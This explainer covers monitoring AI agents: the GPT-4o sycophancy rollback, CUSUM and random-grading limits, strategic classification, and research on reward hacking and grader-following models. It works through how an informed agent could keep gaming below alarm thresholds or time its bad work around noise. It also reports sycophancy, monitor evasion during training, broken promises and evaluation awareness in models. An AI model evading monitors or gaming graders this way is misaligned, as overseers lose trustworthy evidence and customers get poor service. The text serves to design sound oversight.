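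The user results were weaker evidence than they looked because OpenAI's A/B tests rely partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and OpenAI had trained the update partly on the same kind of rating. If users reward flattery, a more flattering model scores better in both training and testing. The experts' impressions were vague, but they were not subject to this bias in user ratings.

The possible harms were also unequal. Holding back the update to investigate would have delayed some improvements. Releasing it risked worsening a service that 500 million people used each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. Under the cost rule, even a modest probability that the testers were right could have justified a delay. In its account, OpenAI doesn't say how often testers had similar doubts about updates that turned out well, so nobody outside the company can estimate that probability.

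The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, OpenAI had concluded from early use and internal signals that something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions late that night, which quickly reduced the problem, and began restoring the previous version on Monday. The full rollback took about 24 hours. Starting with a partial remedy makes sense when it is fast and the complete one is slow. OpenAI could roll back only because it still had a working earlier version.

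OpenAI then changed its release process so that behaviour problems, such as deception, unreliability or an unsuitable personality, can block a launch even if the evidence is qualitative and the A/B tests look good. It also began adding sycophancy tests to the process, promised to give hands-on testing more weight, and planned an optional early trial for some updates. These changes lower the threshold for stopping, so they will probably also delay some harmless updates. If the company records each tester's doubts before launch and compares them with what happens afterwards, it can learn how much weight those doubts deserve.

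## What happens when the agent can see the threshold

OpenAI's user ratings were a weak check on the GPT-4o update partly because the same kind of rating had helped train it. An alarm can fail in a similar way once the agent knows about it or benefits from not triggering it. How badly it fails depends on what the agent can learn about the alarm and how the alarm affects its reward.

### Four degrees of visibility

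| What reaches the agent | What becomes possible |
|---|---|
| The fact that someone monitors it | Better behaviour on outputs that look likely to be graded |
| The alarm threshold | Staying below it, with a margin for noise |
| Its own alarm statistic | Worse work while the statistic is low, better work as it nears the threshold |
| Training or selection that depends on the alarm | Drift towards failures that the monitor misses |

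An agent that knows the threshold still has to stay well below it, because measurement noise can set off the alarm. Suppose the support company raises an alarm when the measured daily gap exceeds 4.24 points, and an agent that knows this holds the true gap at 2 points. The daily measurement has a standard error of 1.41, so the alarm still goes off on about 6% of days, and the agent has only a 3% chance of avoiding an alarm for 60 days. Holding the gap at 1 point raises that chance to 52%. An agent that can also see its alarm statistic needs a smaller margin, because it can behave well whenever noise pushes the statistic up.

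Training or selecting on the alarm can favor agents that evade the monitor, even if they don't know about it or intend to avoid it. Suppose the company writes 100 new versions of its agent. Sixty are honest, 20 pad their answers with headers and bullet points, and 20 invent citations. The monitor flags 5% of the honest versions, 80% of those that pad and 20% of those that invent citations. After the company discards every flagged version, it has 57 honest ones, 4 that pad and 16 that invent citations.

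The monitor caught 20 of the original 40 gaming versions (50%). If the company ran it again on fresh answers from the versions that passed, it would catch about 6 of the 20 remaining gaming versions (32%), even though neither the monitor nor the versions had changed. If invented citations also raise the judge's score, the version the company finally picks will probably invent them.

Reinforcement learning makes this kind of selection at every update if the alarm affects the reward. Even if it doesn't, engineers can select on the alarm by accident when they abandon each prompt that sets it off and keep working on those that don't.

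### What a silent monitor still guarantees

A CUSUM chart limits the total damage even when the agent can see everything. Each day the chart computes $S_t = \max(0,\; S_{t-1} + x_t - r - k)$, which can't be smaller than the second of the two terms in the brackets. So

$$S_t \;\ge\; S_{t-1} + (x_t - r) - k .$$

Starting from $S_0 = 0$ and adding up $T$ days gives

$$S_T \;\ge\; \sum_{t=1}^{T} (x_t - r) \;-\; kT .$$

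If the chart has raised no alarm, $S_T$ is at most $h$, and therefore

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} (x_t - r) \;\le\; h + kT .$$

The left side is the total measured excess of the gap over its normal level. Its unit is the point-day, so a gap two points too wide for three days counts as six. With the support company's settings, $h = 7.05$ and $k = 0.7$, if the chart raises no alarm for 60 days, the total is at most $7.05 + 0.7 \times 60 \approx 49$ point-days, or about 0.8 points a day. In the original example, with no monitor, the excess adds up to about 275 point-days.

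As long as the judge's mean is no lower than it was at the start, quality can't have fallen by more than the gap has grown, so the measured loss of quality is also at most 49 point-days.

This result follows from arithmetic alone, so unlike the bounds on detection delay, it doesn't require the data to be independent or the agent to behave in any particular way. An agent that sees the running sum can choose when to use up the allowance, but it can't exceed the total allowance without setting off the alarm. For example, it could let the gap jump by 7.7 points on one day and then behave normally for the next ten days.

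Over a long period the limit approaches $k$ a day, so the measured gap could average 0.7 points too wide indefinitely. Only an agent that can see the sum and correct for noise could do this. An agent that just held the true gap at 0.7 points would set off the alarm after about 38 days on average.

The company can lower the limit by choosing a smaller $k$. Halving $k$ to 0.35 requires an $h$ of about 11.9 to keep false alarms equally rare, and the 60-day limit then drops from 49 point-days to 33. But the largest possible loss on a single day rises from 7.75 points to about 12.

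Measurement error weakens the guarantee a little. Over 60 days, the sum of the errors in the daily gap has a standard deviation of $1.41 \times \sqrt{60} = 10.9$ point-days. The chance that the chart raises no alarm while the true total gap exceeds 67 point-days is therefore at most about 5%, provided the agent can't influence the errors.

A moving baseline on its own sets no such limit, because it adjusts to slow decline. With a weight of 0.2 and an alarm limit of 4.24 points, an agent could widen the gap by $0.2 \times 4.24 = 0.85$ points every day and, noise aside, never set off the alarm. After 60 days the gap would have grown by more than 50 points. Capping the baseline's total rise at 3 points restores a limit, because any measured gap more than 7.24 points above the level people last verified would then set off the alarm.

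### Grading at random

These limits apply only to what the company measures. Suppose it grades every twentieth conversation and the agent can identify those conversations by counting. Out of 1,000 conversations, the agent could then do careful work on the 50 that are graded and poor work on the other 950, and the measured gap would stay at zero.

Random selection prevents this even if the agent knows the rate. If each conversation has an independent 5% chance of being graded, the probability that people grade at least one of $n$ bad ones is

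$$1 - 0.95^{\,n},$$

which reaches 95% at about $n = 60$. The agent can spread the 60 over a morning or a year without changing the probability. Doubling the rate to 10% brings the number down to 29.

Time still matters to the customers. An agent that makes three false refund promises a day takes 20 days to reach 60. Graders also have to recognise bad conversations. If they notice 70% of false promises, the effective rate is 3.5%, the probability of catching at least one in 60 conversations drops to 88%, and reaching 95% takes about 85 conversations.

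One bad conversation is enough evidence of a problem only if it contains a kind of failure that should never happen. A single false refund promise may justify an investigation, but a single unsolved problem doesn't, because the agent fails to solve 20% of problems on a normal day. For ordinary failures, the company still needs CUSUM or an e-process, and random grading gives these methods representative data.

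### Publishing, hiding or randomising the rule

Random grading hides which outputs count, but the company also has to decide whether to reveal its alarm rule. Computer scientists study this kind of decision under the name *strategic classification*. In the standard model, which Geary and Gouk describe in the 2026 version of *Strategic Classification with Randomised Classifiers*, a decision-maker publishes a rule $f$, and each person with features $x$ changes them to whatever $z$ maximises

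$$f(z) - c(x, z),$$

where $f(z)$ is 1 for acceptance and −1 for rejection, and $c$ is the cost of the change. The decision-maker chooses the rule that will be most accurate after everyone has responded to it.

*The Role of Randomness and Noise in Strategic Classification* (Braverman and Garg, 2020) gives a simple example with scores from 1 to 100, where applicants deserve to pass if their true score is at least 50. In this version, an applicant gains 1 by passing and loses 1/3 for each point faked. If the examiner publishes a pass mark of 50, applicants with true scores of 48 and 49 fake their way up to it. If the pass mark is 52, exactly the deserving applicants pass, because those at 50 and 51 still gain by faking the points they need, while someone at 49 would lose 1 to gain 1 and doesn't bother.

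A company could tighten its threshold in the same way if it knew how easily its agent could reduce the measured gap, but companies rarely know this. The stricter mark also hurts deserving applicants at 50 and 51, who now have to fake points to pass.

Hiding the pass mark looks like a simpler solution. *Strategic Classification in the Dark* (Ghalme, Nair and colleagues, 2021) measures its effect with the *price of opacity*, which is the classifier's error rate when people must guess the rule minus its error rate when they know it. If the result is positive, publishing the rule would be more accurate.

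Suppose the pass mark is 52, with one applicant at each score, and the applicants believe it is 51. The applicant at 50 fakes one point and fails, and the applicant at 51 does nothing and fails. Both deserved to pass and would have passed under a published rule, so secrecy lowers accuracy by two percentage points. The one-point mistake affects applicants at two scores because those who try to pass gather around wherever they think the boundary is. Ghalme and colleagues prove that secrecy reduces accuracy whenever enough people fall into this larger affected group. In their experiments with loan data, secrecy could disproportionately harm users with few social connections to learn from.

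Secrecy can also reduce errors. Suppose the examiner uses the naive pass mark of 50 and the applicants wrongly believe it is 60. Faking enough points to reach 60 isn't worthwhile for anyone at 48 or 49, so secrecy removes both of the errors that a published mark of 50 would cause. This lasts only until the applicants learn the real mark. The computer scientist Moritz Hardt and colleagues, who introduced the standard model in 2016, warned that "secrecy is not a robust solution" because rules leak and outsiders can infer them from decisions. In Germany, volunteers have collected people's credit records to try to reconstruct the secret formula of the credit-scoring company SCHUFA.

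Economists have been more favourable to opacity. *Gaming and Strategic Opacity in Incentive Provision* (Ederer, Holden and Meyer, 2018) traces the idea to Jeremy Bentham, who argued in 1830 that candidates for the civil service would study the whole syllabus if they couldn't predict the questions. In 2004, Gwyn Bevan and Christopher Hood recommended more randomness in the assessment of English hospitals, which were gaming their published performance indicators.

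Ederer and colleagues model someone who divides effort between two tasks and privately knows which is easier. Suppose a hospital has ten units of effort to divide between shorter waits and better follow-up care. The regulator tosses a coin to decide whether to pay £3 per unit for waits and £1 for follow-up, or the reverse, and the hospital learns the result only after dividing its effort. If it puts all ten units into waits, it earns either £30 or £10, while five units on each always earn £20. The average is £20 in both cases, so a hospital that dislikes risk will split its effort evenly.

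The regulator has to pay for this, because people demand more money to accept an uncertain income. Ederer and colleagues find that opacity is more likely to be worth its cost under four conditions:

- The agent has only a weak preference for one task over the other.
- The agent strongly dislikes risk.
- Effort on each task makes effort on the other much more valuable.
- The errors in measuring the two tasks are small or highly correlated.

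The need for risk aversion is a problem for machine learning because ordinary reinforcement learning maximises average reward, and the two ways of dividing effort have the same average. Training would not favour the even split, so the agent would put its effort into whichever task was easier. Choosing between two judges at random for each answer therefore has much the same effect, on average, as rewarding the agent with the mean of their scores.

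The two sides of this dispute mean different things by opacity. Ghalme and colleagues study a fixed rule that people don't know but can learn. In the model of Ederer and colleagues, the agent knows both payment schemes and the odds, and no amount of experience would predict the coin toss. Geary and Gouk compare hiding with randomising directly. In their model acceptance is worth 2 more than rejection, since it moves the outcome from −1 to 1. If the decision-maker picks one of two rules at random for each decision, satisfying only one of them is worth half as much:

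| Cost of satisfying one rule | Cost of satisfying both | Response to one fixed rule | Response to a random choice of two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.8 | Games it | Games both |
| 0.5 | 3 | Games it | Games one and passes half the time |
| 1.5 | 3 | Games it | Doesn't game |
| 2.5 | 4 | Doesn't game | Doesn't game |

Randomising therefore helps when gaming is moderately difficult, and only if the two rules are hard to satisfy together. Geary and Gouk tested this with decision trees on three datasets about house prices, credit and card fraud. At the most favourable level of difficulty for each dataset, a random choice between two trees was 8 to 15 percentage points more accurate than the best single tree. At some other levels, it made no difference or did slightly worse. A third or fourth tree added little.

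People could then pool reports of past decisions, 5% of which were wrong. At first, a single fixed tree that was hidden worked at least as well as the random pair. On the fraud data, the hidden tree lost its advantage within 100 reports, and its accuracy fell to that of a tree everyone knew. The random pair kept its advantage even when people knew both trees. The number of reports will differ elsewhere, but a hidden rule is clearly better suited to a single audit than to a daily monitor whose alarms the agent's developers can see.

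Randomising also has a weakness, because the decision-maker is tempted to stop. In the pass-mark example, suppose the examiner always passes applicants at 51 or above, passes those at 50 two thirds of the time and passes those at 49 one third of the time. Each extra point then raises the chance of passing by too little to be worth faking, so nobody fakes. The examiner would then make fewer mistakes with a fixed mark of 50, but applicants who expect that change will start to fake again. Braverman and Garg prove that random rules which improve accuracy are always unstable in this way unless the examiner can commit to them.

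A company that promises to grade 5% of conversations at random faces the same temptation when service has looked good for a few months and the graders are busy. Geary and Gouk suggest using audited or publicly verifiable random numbers to keep such promises credible. Software can also enforce the randomness, as Thresholdout does by adding noise to its own threshold.

### When results crowd just inside a limit

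When agents can see a threshold, their scores often cluster just inside it. This clustering may show that they are responding to the threshold, but it isn't enough to show that they are gaming the metric, because quality may not have fallen.

England set a target for hospital emergency departments to treat patients within four hours and put strong pressure on hospitals to meet it. Gruber, Hoe and Stoye (2023), in *Saving Lives by Tying Hands*, estimated the effects from how patients' times bunched around the limit. The target cut affected patients' time in the department by 21 minutes. It also distorted medical decisions, leading doctors to treat patients more intensively and admit more of them.

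Mortality nevertheless fell by 14%. Gruber and colleagues compared patients by severity and hospitals by crowding, and concluded that the shorter waits very probably saved lives. The target led doctors to make some decisions just to meet the four-hour limit, but patients were better off overall. A monitor that treated bunching at four hours as proof of falling quality would have recommended abandoning the policy.

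The researchers could tell the difference because they had an independent outcome, deaths, that doctors could not easily improve by changing when patients left the department. The support company also needs an independent measure. Suppose its monitor flags answers whose layout score exceeds 0.6. In the past, about 50 answers a day scored between 0.55 and 0.60 and about 50 between 0.60 and 0.65. Now the counts are 80 and 20, so about 30 answers a day seem to have moved below the limit. They may contain less padding than before, or the same padding in a form the test misses, so people should grade a random sample of answers from just below the limit and compare it with older ones.

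### Using the alarm in training

The same uncertainty arises when a team penalises its agent for setting off the alarm. Fewer alarms could mean that the agent games its judge less or that the monitor detects less of the gaming.

*Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* tested monitors during training on programming problems, medical conversations and short biographies, three settings where the open model Qwen3-4B learns to game its reward. In the programming setting, models learned to evade even highly accurate monitors by exploiting consistent flaws in them. Monitors that passed more information to the training process suppressed gaming more strongly, but models also evaded them more often. Including easier problems in the training data could also reduce gaming.

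A small calculation helps to explain these results. Suppose an exploit earns a reward of 1 and an honest attempt succeeds, and earns 1, with probability $p$. The monitor flags exploits with probability $q$ and honest attempts with probability $f$, and each flag costs a penalty $P$. An exploit then earns $1 - qP$ on average and an honest attempt earns $p - fP$. Training favours honesty when

$$q > f + \frac{1-p}{P}.$$

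With $p = 0.3$, $f = 0.05$ and $P = 1$, the monitor has to catch more than 75% of an exploit's uses. If it catches 90% of one exploit's uses and 20% of another's, the penalty deters the agent from the first but leaves the second as its highest-reward option. The monitor's accuracy on the exploit it handles worst therefore matters more than its average accuracy.

Easier problems raise $p$. At $p = 0.6$ the monitor needs to catch only 45%, which may be why easier problems helped. Doubling the penalty lowers the required catch rate from 75% to 40%, but it also doubles the loss when the monitor flags an honest answer by mistake.

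Filtering flagged answers out of training, instead of penalising them, gives the agent less information about the monitor but is also less effective. The exploits it misses still earn a reward of 1 each, compared with an average of 0.3 for honest attempts, so training continues to favour them, though with fewer examples.

Training against a monitor can still work well. The researchers used what they had learned from the programming problems to design better monitors for the other two settings, and gaming fell to zero from between 70% and 100%. They could confirm this because they had built the settings and could identify the gaming independently. A company whose alarms fall to zero has no such independent check, so it should keep at least one source of evidence, such as the random human grades, out of training.

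Akter and colleagues tested their Evaluator Stress Test against models that had a description of the test and instructions to avoid detection:

| | Uninformed agent | Informed agent |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | 74.2% | 65.9% |
| Recall | 78.6% | 68.7% |
| Honest answers flagged | 5.1% | 12.3% |

These figures together imply that gaming was more common in the second test, at about 26% of answers compared with 16% in the first. More gaming makes any flag more likely to be correct, so precision would have fallen further if the rate had stayed the same. At the 17% rate used earlier for the support company, an informed agent would produce about 117 correct flags and 102 false ones a day, a precision of 53%. Most of the drop comes from false flags, which more than doubled, and the paper doesn't explain why.

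A system that combined the stress test with correlation tracking, a check for invalid reasoning and a judge with stricter instructions reached 78.1% precision and 74.3% recall when the models were trying to evade all of them at once. That precision is higher than the stress test's result against an uninformed agent, but the stricter judge accounts for much of the difference. With that judge and no evasion, the reported precision was 78.9% and the recall 79.1%, so evasion lowered the combined system's recall by about five points and barely changed its precision. This supports using several monitors that fail in different ways, although the models were instructed to evade them and were not rewarded for doing so over a long training run.

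### Models that follow the grader

An agent might also learn during training to do whatever it expects a grader to reward. It would then behave well as long as the grader rewarded good behaviour, and its scores would match those of an agent that follows its developers' intentions.

In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) separate the two possibilities by changing what a model has learned about its grader. They train one copy of the model on invented articles and papers stating that the grader rewards finishing a task by any means, while the company's leadership wants honesty. They train a second copy on documents stating the reverse. Both copies then get a programming task they can finish only by breaking a promise to a supervisor. If the model follows the grader, the first copy should break the promise more often than the second,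 and if it follows the leadership, less often.

The researchers applied this to versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points in a training run that concentrated on capabilities and included no safety training:

| | Promise broken if the grader rewards finishing | Promise broken if the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier version | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Later version | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

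The later version was already breaking its promise about 87% of the time before it saw any documents. Learning that the grader rewarded honesty changed its behaviour. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), a shorter account of the work by the same team, reports a similar pattern in a second test, where the model faces bad consequences unless it falsifies reports to a regulator.

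The researchers also measured harmless choices of programming style, such as which kind of loop to use. Averaged over 14 coding tests, the model's tendency to follow the grader's preference rose during training, while its tendency to follow other authorities' preferences changed little. The trend was stronger in some tests than in others. In a separate check with gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model, a version trained to cheat on tests shifted towards the grader's preference by an average of 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the ordinary version.

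These results come from unfinished versions of one line of o3 models, so they can't show how often released models behave this way. But they show that a model's good behaviour can depend on what it has learned about its grader, which is a problem for any monitor that relies on tests. A model like the later version would do well on an honesty test if it inferred that the test rewarded honesty. Højmark and colleagues add that penalising the model's failures might only teach it what graders reward in those situations, without changing how it behaves elsewhere.

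Current models also show signs of recognising tests. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), summarised by Mowshowitz (2026) in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, reports that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of evaluation awareness than GPT-6 Astra but scored about the same on most alignment tests. Similar scores are hard to interpret if one model is more likely to have recognised the test. OpenAI had already cautioned in its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) that observing no failures doesn't establish reliability in other settings.

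Grading a random sample of real conversations after they end avoids part of this problem, because nothing marks a conversation as a test while the agent is handling it. The agent can still learn to satisfy hurried graders instead of customers, so the company also needs the experts' occasional checks against refund records.
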